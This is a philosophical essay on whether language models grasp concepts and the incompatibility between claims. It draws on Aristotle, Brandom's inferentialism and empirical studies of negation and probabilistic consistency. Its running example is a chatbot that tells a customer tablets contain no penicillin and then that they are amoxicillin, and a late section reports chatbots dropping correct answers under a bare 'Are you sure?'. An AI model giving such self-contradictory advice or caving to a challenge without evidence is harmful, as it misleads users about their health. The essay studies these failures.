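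Word2Vec and GloVe, simple systems from more than ten years ago that give each word one fixed vector, scored about as well on categories as modern language models. Few people would say that Word2Vec has the concept BIRD, so agreement on categories can't be enough for having it. The poor result on typicality doesn't show that models lack the concept either, because the distance between two vectors may be a bad measure of what a model can do with the words. Shani and colleagues needed access to the vectors, so they couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

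They also claim that models organise concepts more efficiently than people. They score a set of groups by adding two quantities, the information needed to specify which group an item is in and the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups scored lower than the human categories. But the sorting algorithm works by making those distances small, so its groups had a built-in advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes.

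*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), which Xu and colleagues later published in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2025), compared people's judgements of 4,442 concepts with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models matched people well on features such as emotion but less well on sensory and motor features, such as how strongly people associate a thing with touch or bodily movement. GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did, and the study links this improvement to GPT-4's training on images.

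Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract concepts such as justice. In one experiment, they asked models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 nouns. They sorted the answers into kinds, such as sensory experience, emotion and word association, and compared the proportions for each noun with those from people. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models gave more word associations than people did and fewer properties about emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

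When the researchers instead asked models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as how closely a word relates to emotion, larger models did better, and the best correlation rose to 0.76, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.89. So the models had much of the information but didn't produce it unprompted in the way people do. The 0.97 makes the gap in the first experiment look larger than it would between individuals, because it compares one group's average with another's, and a single person's list would match the average less closely.

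*The Grounding Gap* mainly shows that models' conceptions differ from ours, as the customer's differs from the pharmacologist's. Two people can share the concept of justice even if the word makes one think of courtrooms and the other of an unfair teacher. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model has a different concept. It is better evidence of where a model might use a word differently from us, for example in judging which remarks would hurt someone.

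A high correlation wouldn't settle whether a model shares our concepts either. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text develop a shared conceptual structure that predicts people's judgements and resembles patterns of activity in their brains. This is evidence that text alone can teach a system how our concepts are related. But Putnam's concepts of elm and beech had the same place in his thinking, even though the two words refer to different trees. A model could likewise match our whole arrangement of concepts while confusing two drugs that people write about in nearly the same way. The match would be little evidence of which drug its word refers to. To find that out, we would need to know what the model's use of the word tracks, and whether it defers to a pharmacologist when they disagree.

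## What one claim excludes

Suppose the chatbot does share the customer's concept of a penicillin. Then its two sentences about the tablets conflict, and she needs to know whether it grasps that. A claim is useful to her only because of what it rules out. "These tablets contain no penicillin-type antibiotic" helps her because, if it is true, the tablets can't be amoxicillin. If the chatbot would write anything else about the same tablets, even something that contradicts this sentence, she has learned nothing from it. Several philosophers go further and argue that a speaker who rules nothing out hasn't made a claim.

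### Aristotle's challenge

The oldest version of the argument comes from Book IV (Gamma) of the *Metaphysics*, where Aristotle defends the principle of non-contradiction, that the same attribute cannot both belong and not belong to the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. Aristotle didn't think anyone could prove this from something more certain. Instead, he tried to get people who reject the principle to reveal that they rely on it.

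The opponent only has to say a word that means something to himself and to somebody else, such as "man", without asserting anything. If by "man" he means "two-footed animal", then anything that is a man must be a two-footed animal, and can't at the same time fail to be one. The word may have several meanings, since we could give each its own word, but if it had infinitely many it would mean nothing. So by meaning something definite, the opponent has already excluded some things from being men. If he refuses to mean anything, we can't argue with him, and Aristotle compares him to a vegetable.

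Scholars disagree about how much this proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* points out that Aristotle's opponent holds the extreme view that everything is both so and not so. Someone who accepted only one or two contradictions could still mean something definite by almost every word. It is also unclear whether Aristotle wanted to show that the principle is true or only that nobody can disbelieve it. The customer needs neither conclusion, only the point that a speaker who excluded nothing by "penicillin" would mean nothing by it.

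Aristotle also appeals to what people do. A man who thinks he should walk to Megara sets off instead of staying at home, and if there is a well in his path he goes round it. He evidently doesn't think falling in is both good and not good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this, since someone might act as if he had such beliefs without having them, but it adds that anyone who suggests this needs to explain how acting as if one believes something differs from believing it.

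### Ruling out possibilities

Robert Stalnaker's "Assertion" (1978) applies the same idea to conversation. Speakers take certain things for granted, which leaves a set of ways the world might be. To assert something is to propose removing from that set every possibility in which it is false. If nobody objects, those possibilities are removed.

Suppose a pharmacist and a customer start with four possibilities: the tablets are amoxicillin, ampicillin (another penicillin), ibuprofen or paracetamol. "They contain no penicillin-type antibiotic" rules out the first two. "They are either amoxicillin or something else" rules out none, so the customer learns nothing about the tablets from it.

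Stalnaker's first rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* gives it, is that what a speaker asserts should be true in some of the remaining possibilities but not in all of them. The chatbot's second sentence breaks this rule. Once the customer has accepted that the tablets contain no penicillin, "These tablets are amoxicillin" is false in every possibility she has left. If she accepted both claims, she would have no possibilities left. A competent speaker would first have to restore the excluded possibilities, for example by saying "Sorry, I was wrong".

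"Amoxicillin is a penicillin" seems to be true in every possible situation, so on this account it removes no possibilities, yet it could save the customer's life. Stalnaker answers that such a sentence can remove possibilities about what words mean. Before she heard it, the customer hadn't ruled out that "amoxicillin" was the name of some other kind of drug. His account also doesn't explain how a speaker notices that two sentences together leave no possibility open, which the customer needs the chatbot to do.

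In "Why 'Not'?" (1990), Huw Price imagined talking to someone who lacks the concept of negation. This person says that Fred is in the kitchen and sets off to find him. You tell him that Fred is in the garden. He accepts this, but says that Fred is also in the kitchen and sets off for the kitchen again. You protest that there is no Fred in the kitchen. He accepts that too, but says the important thing is that Fred is in it.

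You can't correct this speaker, because he adds whatever you tell him to his stock of claims and never removes anything. Teaching him the word "not" wouldn't help, since he would accept "Fred is not in the kitchen" as one more fact. Price concluded that grasping incompatibility is more basic than using "not", and that we have the word so that we can point out incompatibilities to one another. Price's speaker isn't quite Aristotle's vegetable, because his actions do rule something out when he walks to the kitchen and not to the garden.

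### Form and subject matter

"Fred is in the kitchen" and "Fred is in the garden" conflict, though neither contains a "not", because a person can't be in two places at once. If we replace "Fred" with "mould", the conflict disappears, because there can be mould in both places.

Replacing words in this way distinguishes a formal contradiction from a material incompatibility. "These tablets are amoxicillin" and "These tablets are not amoxicillin" formally contradict each other, since they still clash if we replace "amoxicillin" in both with any other drug. The chatbot's two sentences are only materially incompatible, because changing "amoxicillin" to "ibuprofen" removes the clash.

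We could turn the chatbot's pair into a formal contradiction by adding the premise "Amoxicillin is a penicillin-type antibiotic". Some philosophers think that every material incompatibility is really a formal one with an unstated premise. But stating the premise isn't always enough, for a reason Lewis Carroll gave in an 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise adds this to his premises but still doesn't draw the conclusion, and the same thing happens with every further rule. In the same way, Price's speaker could accept that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and even that the chatbot's sentences can't both be true, and still accept both. However many sentences a speaker accepts, at some point they have to treat one claim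 as excluding another.

### Brandom's parrot

The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that having a concept requires this ability. As Wanderer notes in *Parrots*, Brandom often introduces his view by asking how a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red differs from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, answers that the parrot doesn't know that a red thing is coloured, or that it can't be wholly green. The parrot infers nothing from the noise, so the noise only labels things and doesn't describe them.

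He makes the same point with a person instead of the parrot. Suppose someone gives you a wand that lights up when you point it at anything "grivey". You discover that cats and doorknobs are grivey but dogs and microphones aren't. You can now apply the word without making a mistake, but you have no idea what you are saying about a cat when you call it grivey, because nothing follows from the claim.

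Inferentialism is the view that a claim's content lies in what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. Knowing when to say something is therefore only part of understanding it. In one of Brandom's examples, "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" are appropriate in the same circumstances. But only the first rules out that lightning is about to kill the speaker. Someone who knew when to say each sentence, but not what each excludes, would miss this difference.

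Many philosophers would explain the parrot differently, because they think content comes from representation. On their view, "red" excludes "green" because of what the two words represent, since no surface can be both colours all over. They take the ability to tell what excludes what as a sign of understanding, whereas Brandom thinks understanding consists in it. Inferentialists also face the same problem as conceptual role semantics, since they have to say which of a claim's connections a speaker must grasp. But both sides agree that a speaker for whom "red" excluded nothing wouldn't understand the word.

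### Commitment and entitlement

When a pharmacist tells a customer that the tablets contain no penicillin, the customer can ask how she knows, and can complain if the claim is false. The pharmacist has taken on a commitment, which is something a speaker can be asked to defend or withdraw. If she has read the label, she also has an entitlement to the claim, meaning adequate reason for it. A pharmacist who guessed would have the commitment without the entitlement.

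Brandom calls two claims incompatible when commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. The definition doesn't mention truth, and it allows someone to be committed to both claims. A pharmacist who says that some tablets contain no penicillin and that they are amoxicillin has both commitments. Even if she read the box carefully, she isn't entitled to either claim until she withdraws one.

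The parrot doesn't have commitments in this sense. We can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby, but only as we might from a light sensor. When a person reports that a traffic light is red, by contrast, we can use what she said as a premise and hold her to it. (Whether anyone can hold a machine to what it writes is a further question.)

### Entailment as shared exclusion

Brandom also uses incompatibility to say when one claim follows from another. For single claims, p entails q when everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p. If we write I(p) for the set of claims incompatible with p, then

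p entails q if and only if I(q) ⊆ I(p)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Here are five claims about the tablets, where "only" means that there is no other drug in them:

| Claim | What it excludes from the list |
|---|---|
| Contains a penicillin-type antibiotic | Contains none; is only ibuprofen |
| Contains none | Contains a penicillin-type antibiotic; is only amoxicillin; is only ampicillin |
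| Is only amoxicillin | Contains none; is only ibuprofen; is only ampicillin |
| Is only ampicillin | Contains none; is only ibuprofen; is only amoxicillin |
| Is only ibuprofen | Contains a penicillin-type antibiotic; is only amoxicillin; is only ampicillin |

"Is only amoxicillin" excludes everything that "contains a penicillin-type antibiotic" excludes, so the first claim entails the second. The first claim is more specific and also excludes "is only ampicillin", which the second does not exclude. So the second does not entail the first, which is the right result.

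But the table also gives a wrong result. "Contains none" and "is only ibuprofen" exclude exactly the same claims, so by the definition each entails the other, and any tablets without penicillin would have to be ibuprofen. This happens because the list is too short. If we add "is only paracetamol", then "is only ibuprofen" excludes it and "contains none" doesn't, so the unwanted entailment disappears. Fermüller, in *Some Critical Remarks on Incompatibility Semantics*, gives the extreme case of a language with just two sentences, which are compatible. Nothing excludes either of them, so each entails the other, even if one is about tablets and the other is about Fred. The definition is therefore reliable only in a language with enough alternatives.

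Some clashes need more than two claims. "The tablets contain amoxicillin", "They contain clavulanic acid" and "They have only one active ingredient" can't all be true, although any two of them can. So Brandom's full theory, incompatibility semantics, starts by sorting sets of claims into coherent and incoherent ones. Brandom assumes that an incoherent set stays incoherent whatever we add to it, which doesn't always fit ordinary reasoning. "She is allergic to penicillin" seems to clash with "She can safely take amoxicillin", but not once we add that a hospital has just desensitised her to amoxicillin.

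### The rules for "not" and "and"

Fermüller and Hafner, in *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics*, set out the rules by which Brandom adds logical words to this picture. For any set of claims X and any claims F and G:

- X together with "not F" is incoherent if and only if X entails F.
- X together with "F and G" is incoherent if and only if X together with F and G as separate claims is incoherent.

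The rule for "not" makes "not F" the weakest claim that excludes F. "They are only ibuprofen" and "They are only paracetamol" both exclude "They contain a penicillin-type antibiotic", so both entail that the tablets don't contain one. This agrees with Price, since it explains "not" in terms of incompatibility rather than the reverse. Under the rule for "and", a combined claim can exclude something that neither part excludes on its own. "They contain amoxicillin and clavulanic acid" excludes "They have only one active ingredient", but neither half does.

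A theory of meaning should help to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before. Fermüller shows that Brandom's theory doesn't do this in the way Brandom claimed, because we can't always work out what a complex sentence excludes from what simpler sentences exclude. The table above simply listed "is only amoxicillin" as excluding "contains none". Suppose we cross out "contains none" and try to recover that exclusion from the rule for "not", by working out whether "only amoxicillin" excludes "not penicillin-type". Under the rule, it does if "only amoxicillin" entails "penicillin-type", which it does if everything that excludes "penicillin-type" also excludes "only amoxicillin". But "not penicillin-type" is one of the things that exclude "penicillin-type", so we have to know whether it excludes "only amoxicillin", which is the question we started with. The rule is satisfied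 whether we answer yes or no.

Brandom can get the right answer by assuming that adding "not" to a language never changes the entailments among its existing sentences. In the table, "only amoxicillin" entailed "penicillin-type" before we added "not", so it must still do so, and the exclusion follows. But Fermüller and Hafner object that this assumption isn't among Brandom's rules and can preserve mistakes. In a language whose only sentences were "is only amoxicillin" and "contains a penicillin-type antibiotic", each would entail the other, because neither would have anything to exclude. If we then added "not" under this assumption, "contains a penicillin-type antibiotic" would still wrongly entail "is only amoxicillin".

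Fermüller and Hafner also criticise the treatment of "or" and "if". Brandom's theory has no rules for them and treats them as abbreviations, so that "F or G" just means "not both not F and not G". This definition works in classical logic but not in some rival logics, so the theory already assumes a particular logic, although it was supposed to derive logic from the practice of giving reasons. Fermüller and Hafner suggest modelling that practice directly, as a game in which one player defends a claim and another questions it.

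These criticisms count against the claim that the theory explains how we learn language, and against its account of logical words. They don't affect the definition of incompatibility or its use to compare single claims in a language with plenty of alternatives, and the customer needs nothing more.

### Three levels of grasp

The customer wants the chatbot to grasp that its claims exclude each other, but "grasp" could mean several things. At the lowest level, it means that a system doesn't produce incompatible claims. This is easy to achieve. A rule could stop a label printer from printing "penicillin-free" on any box with the product code for amoxicillin, and a speaker who made only vague remarks would avoid incompatible claims too.

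A system recognises a clash if it can tell, when shown two claims, that they can't both be true. A pharmacology student who has memorised which drugs are penicillins can do this in an exam. She might still make both claims herself an hour later, either because she doesn't notice the clash or because, like Carroll's tortoise, she doesn't care about it. So recognising clashes doesn't guarantee avoiding them.

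The customer most needs a system that treats a contradiction between its claims as a reason to give one up. A careful pharmacist who has called the tablets penicillin-free and then reads "amoxicillin" on the box withdraws the first claim because the second has better support, whichever the customer would prefer. She also changes whatever depended on the first claim, so she takes the tablets back and adds a warning to the customer's record. A chatbot that apologised for the contradiction but left amoxicillin in the customer's basket would have withdrawn the claim without correcting what depended on it.

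A system can have one of these abilities without the others, so a test of one doesn't settle whether it has the rest. Experimenters who ask a model whether two sentences are compatible are testing whether it recognizes a clash. To find out whether it treats the clash as a reason, they have to observe what the model does after it has made both claims.

### People who contradict themselves

Aristotle claimed that nobody can believe that the same thing both is and isn't so. He added that people who say such things don't necessarily believe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his argument for the first claim bad, because he confuses believing that something is false with not believing that it is true. And people do hold inconsistent beliefs. For example, the patient avoids all penicillins but trusts the amoxicillin in her cupboard, which is a penicillin. So it seems unfair to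 hold a chatbot to a stricter standard.

The best reply is that the requirement is about what people ought to do, not what they always do. Brandom's definition already allows someone to be committed to incompatible claims. The patient understands both of her claims if she would give one up once somebody told her what amoxicillin is. But she can't behave like Price's speaker about everything, because then we would have no reason to think she had claimed anything.

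But sometimes it is reasonable to notice an inconsistency and give nothing up. The best-known case is the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. An author has good evidence for every statement in her book and believes each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers surely does. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet each of them seems reasonable.

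Suppose a pharmacist has checked 300 labels and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. She should be confident of each label and also confident that at least one is wrong. Brandom's definition is plainly too demanding if we apply it strictly to sets of claims. Her commitment to 299 of the labels being right and at least one of the 300 being wrong would preclude entitlement to the remaining one. Since this is true whichever label we leave out, she wouldn't be entitled to rely on any of them. Some philosophers conclude that we should talk here about degrees of confidence instead of belief, since her degrees of confidence are consistent. Others say that a person can reasonably believe each of many claims without believing that all of them are true.

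Neither response excuses the chatbot. If two claims can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so they can't both be more than 50 per cent likely. With 301 claims that can't all be true, each could have a probability as high as 300/301, or about 99.7 per cent. The preface paradox depends on spreading a small risk of error over many claims, but the chatbot made only two claims about one box of tablets, and no evidence could make it reasonable to be confident of both.

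### Logicians who accept contradictions

Some logicians, called dialetheists, think that a few contradictions are true. Their favourite example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true, so they conclude that it is both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their complaint that Aristotle's arguments for the principle of non-contradiction assume the principle itself, though he would have agreed that any argument for it must do so.

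Dialetheists don't think Fred is in both the kitchen and the garden, and they would be as alarmed as anyone by the chatbot's advice. They also need to rule things out. A dialetheist who says the liar sentence is both true and false disagrees with people who say it is only false. She can't express this disagreement just by adding "not" to their claim, because on her view a claim and its negation are sometimes both true. Graham Priest, the best-known dialetheist, therefore treats rejecting a claim as different from accepting its negation. This supports Price's view that excluding is more basic than "not".

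Dialetheism does draw attention to a weakness in Brandom's rules. In classical logic, a contradiction entails every claim. The same is true in incompatibility semantics, because an incoherent set of claims stays incoherent whatever we add to it. It therefore excludes every claim, and so entails every claim. By these rules, the chatbot's two sentences entail that the pharmacy is in Peru. People don't reason this way. A pharmacist who discovers that her records about one box conflict doesn't start to doubt her address. Logics in which a contradiction doesn't entail everything are called paraconsistent, and one can use them without believing that any contradiction is true. They better describe someone whose beliefs conflict on one subject but are consistent on others.

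### Thinking without "not"

Infants and many animals seem to think, but it is doubtful that they grasp negation. So perhaps it is too much to require that anyone who makes a claim or has a concept know what it excludes. Brandom doesn't mind if people who want to include animals and infants use "concept" for mere labels, as long as they don't assume that those labels have the consequences that real descriptions have.

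A more generous answer is that a creature can treat one thing as excluding another without having a word or concept for "not". A dog that expects its bowl in the kitchen, but turns round when it sees the bowl in the garden, has given up one expectation because of another. Ancient philosophers discussed a dog that tracked its prey to a meeting of three roads, sniffed two of them without finding the scent, and ran down the third without sniffing. They disagreed about whether it had reasoned "not this one, not that one, so the other". It may only have come to expect the prey more strongly on the remaining road, but even then, finding no scent on the first two changed what it did about the third.

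Real parrots may also do better than Brandom's imaginary one. Irene Pepperberg trained a grey parrot, Alex, to answer questions about whether two objects differed in colour, shape or material. A bird that answers "colour" when asked how a red key and a green key differ seems to treat red and green as alternatives of the same kind. Treating "red" as a reason to withdraw "green" requires more than this.

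So a thinker can probably rule something out without having "not" or being able to say that two claims conflict. This makes it easier to credit animals with thoughts. It doesn't lower the standard for the chatbot, because it wrote that the tablets contain no penicillin-type antibiotic, and the customer is relying on the "no".

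## Testing whether models keep incompatible claims apart

The customer is relying on the "no" in the chatbot's first sentence. A speaker who understands a claim should give a different answer when someone adds "not" to the question. This is easy to test, and researchers began testing it before chatbots were common.

### Adding "not"

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, took tens of thousands of fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "Birds can ___", and inserted a negation into each. They gave both versions to five models, including two sizes of Google's BERT. The larger BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". On the largest set of facts, it gave the same top answer to both versions in 45 per cent of the pairs, and one version of ELMo, an older model, did so in 89 per cent.

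These models had only learned to predict words, and "Birds cannot ___" has no single right ending. The overlap shows that "not" had little effect on their predictions, not that they had claimed anything about birds. Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT model on an artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The model memorised these sentences but scored only 0.2 out of 1 on new ones. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it got every new one right. So the network could learn how "not" works, but it hadn't learned this from predicting text.

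Larger models made similar mistakes when answering questions. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2 70b, a 2023 Meta model, answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether it is not one.

Current models still often give the same answer to a question and its negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They tested eight models on about half of the pairs, asked each question separately, and counted only cases where the model got the ordinary question right. In those cases, the models gave the same answer to the negated question between 37 and 71 per cent of the time. The rate was 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

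But people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so someone who heard the question might take the "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and clear, but didn't require them to sound natural. They also found that models repeated an answer more often when the models were more confident of it, which they take as a sign that models don't use what they know to work out what to exclude. But a reader who suspected a slip would show the same pattern, because she could answer the intended question only if she knew the answer. These figures may therefore overstate how often a model would miss a "not" that a customer had good reason to use.

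The evidence from inside the models is harder to explain away. In four open models, adding "not" weakened the retrieval of the original answer and boosted a default alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris" for capitals. This default stayed much the same whichever answer the question excluded. A model that does this will usually answer correctly, but it is more likely to fail when its default is the excluded answer.

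Ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions hid this problem. On the kind of question used in training, Gemma 3-12B, a Google model, changed its answer 58 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 97 per cent after. But the model now relied on a few stock alternatives. When the original answer was already its preferred alternative, fine-tuning lowered the rate from 34 to 19 per cent. A model can therefore score highly on a negation test by habitually naming something else.

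A model can also score poorly on negation while still responding to it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and checked which of two answers each model preferred. The models were right on 92 to 97 per cent of the prompts without a negation but only 45 to 58 per cent of those with one, which is close to guessing. Yet in at least 95 per cent of pairs, adding the negation shifted the model's preference towards the right answer, but often not far enough for the model to prefer it.

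Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to late parts of the network that go straight from "amphibian" to "frog". When they switched off those parts, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 per cent. These figures are slightly inflated because they report the best result from many possible places to intervene. Still, the models had evidently processed the "not" before something else overrode it. On classical accounts of human negation, people also first represent the claim that a sentence denies and then revise it, so activating "frog" in response to "not an amphibian" is not in itself a defect.

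*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not". A chatbot that handles "unsafe" correctly may therefore fail with "not safe".

### Answers in separate conversations

Suppose the chatbot gives a probability of 0.8 that a box of tablets contains penicillin and, in another conversation, a probability of 0.4 that the same box contains none. We can treat these probabilities as prices at which it would buy or sell bets that return 1 if they win. If it buys both bets, it pays 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Exactly one bet will win and return 1, so the chatbot loses 0.2 whatever is in the tablets. If its probabilities had added up to only 0.8, someone could have bought both bets from it for 0.8 and collected 1. So even without testing the tablets, we know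 that at least one of the chatbot's probabilities is wrong, although we can't tell which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this kind of reasoning to test models on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probability of an event, such as women making up over half of the US Senate in 2035, and asked separately for the probability that it would not happen. They counted a strong violation when the two probabilities added up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8. Across 175 pairs of questions, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers were strong violations in 52.6 per cent of cases and GPT-4's in 10.9 per cent. Random variation between answers probably explains only a small part of this, since it accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in a similar test with reworded questions.

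They then told the models to write out the opposite question and answer both together, and GPT-4's strong violations fell to 2.9 per cent. Once a model has written "70 per cent" for a claim, it can write "30 per cent" for the opposite just by subtracting. So consistency within a single reply may reflect only the text the model has just written. When answers agree across separate conversations, the model can't have copied one from the other, so the agreement is better evidence of a view stored in its weights.

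Even then, the agreement may be cheap. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a forecaster who answered 50 per cent to everything would pass the negation check. They used ten different checks, and scored each inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. If the model gives a claim probability a and its negation probability b, the profit is

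V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This differs from the simple loss of 0.2 because the trader's own bets move the prices. For 0.8 and 0.4, V is about 0.049, nearly five times the 0.01 threshold at which Paleka and colleagues record a failure.

The formula penalizes errors near certainty more heavily. The probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, as do 0.89 and 0.01, but V is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The heavier penalty suits the pharmacy example. If the chatbot gives 0.89 to "contain no penicillin" and 0.01 to "contain penicillin", the customer's risk is 11 per cent according to the first answer and 1 per cent according to the second.

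By this standard o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check in 52 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on where the questions came from. It failed about as often when the researchers only reworded a question. It failed less often, in 18 to 27 per cent of cases, when the check was whether it gave a claim no more probability than anything that follows from that claim. We can't conclude that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4, because the threshold for failure was much stricter.

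Paleka and colleagues also wrote a program that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the guaranteed profit. The answers became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Consistency on one check therefore doesn't have to come from a better understanding of the subject. A demanding check can still be informative about accuracy. On one set of questions, forecasters that were more consistent about conditional probabilities were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 between consistency error and forecasting error.

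Inconsistency doesn't show that a system understands nothing either. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. Rotating or mirroring the board without affecting the game could change the program's estimate of its chance of winning by up to 69 per cent, though large changes were rare. People fail such checks too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

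The best current models do well when the evidence is in front of them. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models 1,590 prompts each to test whether they obeyed the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a box came from shelf A, where 90 per cent of boxes are amoxicillin, and a 40 per cent chance that it came from shelf B, where 20 per cent are. The probability that it is amoxicillin must then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed this kind of target by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, which is two or three percentage points for probabilities near 50 per cent. Nearly all the models passed simpler checks. Longer reasoning didn't explain why some models were more coherent, since the most coherent ones used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer and three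 less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

Potash's prompts were artificial and supplied the records that the models needed. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) instead considers forecasts about real events, and describes them as usually incoherent when people ask a model about related events one at a time. For example, a model may give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5 per cent than of winning by at least 1 per cent.

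### Which models ought to be consistent

We criticise people for inconsistent beliefs because they ought to be consistent, but it isn't obvious that a language model ought to be. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person who believes a contradiction is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because norms of rationality don't apply to it.

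They argue that a model with only pretraining is like the toaster in this respect, even if its internal states represent the world. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but the model is trained to match text that contradicts itself. If half of the websites about a herbal remedy call it safe and half call it dangerous, a good model of the text should make both continuations likely.

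Post-training can change this. When developers reward truthful answers, they select internal states because they help produce truths. Hofweber and colleagues think those states can then count as beliefs, with truth as their standard. Incompatible beliefs can't all be true, so a model that has them falls short of that standard.

A similar argument applies to probabilities. Suppose we penalise each probability by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The chatbot gave 0.8 to "contain penicillin" and 0.4 to "contain none". Compare this with 0.7 and 0.3:

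| Probabilities | Penalty if there is penicillin | Penalty if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The coherent pair does better whatever the tablets contain. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that does better in this way. So anything that aims at accuracy ought to be coherent, even if it never places a bet.

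The weak point is that raters reward what they believe is true, as Hofweber and colleagues concede. They also note that chatbots have had both kinds of training, so when we find an inconsistency we can't easily tell whether the model has failed to be rational or has accurately copied inconsistent text. To separate the two, researchers would have to pretrain a model on text whose consistency they control. But copying inconsistent text hardly explains the case of the pharmacy's chatbot, because nobody has written contradictory web pages about this customer's box, and pharmacology texts agree that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

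### Changing one fact

If someone changes one of a model's claims, whatever depends on it should change too. In 2024, Roi Cohen and colleagues built a test of this called RippleEdits. They replaced single facts using editing methods that alter a model's weights, then asked the model about the consequences. For example, an edit that gives a man a new father may also give him new siblings. The methods of the time often changed the target fact without changing what followed from it. Hofweber and colleagues also report that updated models in their own experiments fell far short of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

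These failures may reflect problems with the editing methods more than with the models. If a surgeon replaced one of a pharmacist's memories while she slept, she might wake up with inconsistent beliefs and need time to notice. Hofweber and colleagues similarly describe an edit as something that happens to a model from outside, not as its response to a reason, but they add that the model ought to be consistent afterwards however it came to change. Slocum and colleagues have since found that training a model on many documents that take a new fact for granted implants the fact better than direct editing does.

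It can also be unclear which consequences to expect. Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it calls Augmentin a brand of ibuprofen. The model could then conclude either that Augmentin doesn't treat infections or that ibuprofen does. Each conclusion would restore consistency, so the engineer needs to decide before the test which answers she will accept, and why.

### Giving way under challenge

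A model would be useless to the customer if it never withdrew a claim, or if it withdrew every claim she questioned. In 2023 several research groups reported that chatbots often changed correct answers when a user merely asked whether they were sure. Those models are old, but the experimental design is still useful because it separates the effect of a user's doubt from the effect of evidence.

A bare challenge is some evidence of a mistake, since people are more likely to question a wrong answer. Suppose a pharmacist is 90 per cent sure of her answer, and customers ask "Are you sure?" twice as often when she is wrong as when she is right. The question lowers the odds that she is right from 9:1 to 9:2, so she should be about 82 per cent sure. That is a reason to check the label again, but not to reverse her answer.

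Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for the opposite failure, in which a model acknowledges that its claims conflict but withdraws neither. In November 2025 he asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It wrote that AI companions could provide "genuine comfort" and that a ban would be disproportionate. Muhammad then told it to suppose that long-term studies had found that these companions increased social withdrawal and worsened mental health. The model replied that this would "create significant tension" with its earlier answer and would weaken the case against a ban. But it kept treating the findings as hypothetical and never wrote that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how to revise a view but didn't revise its own.

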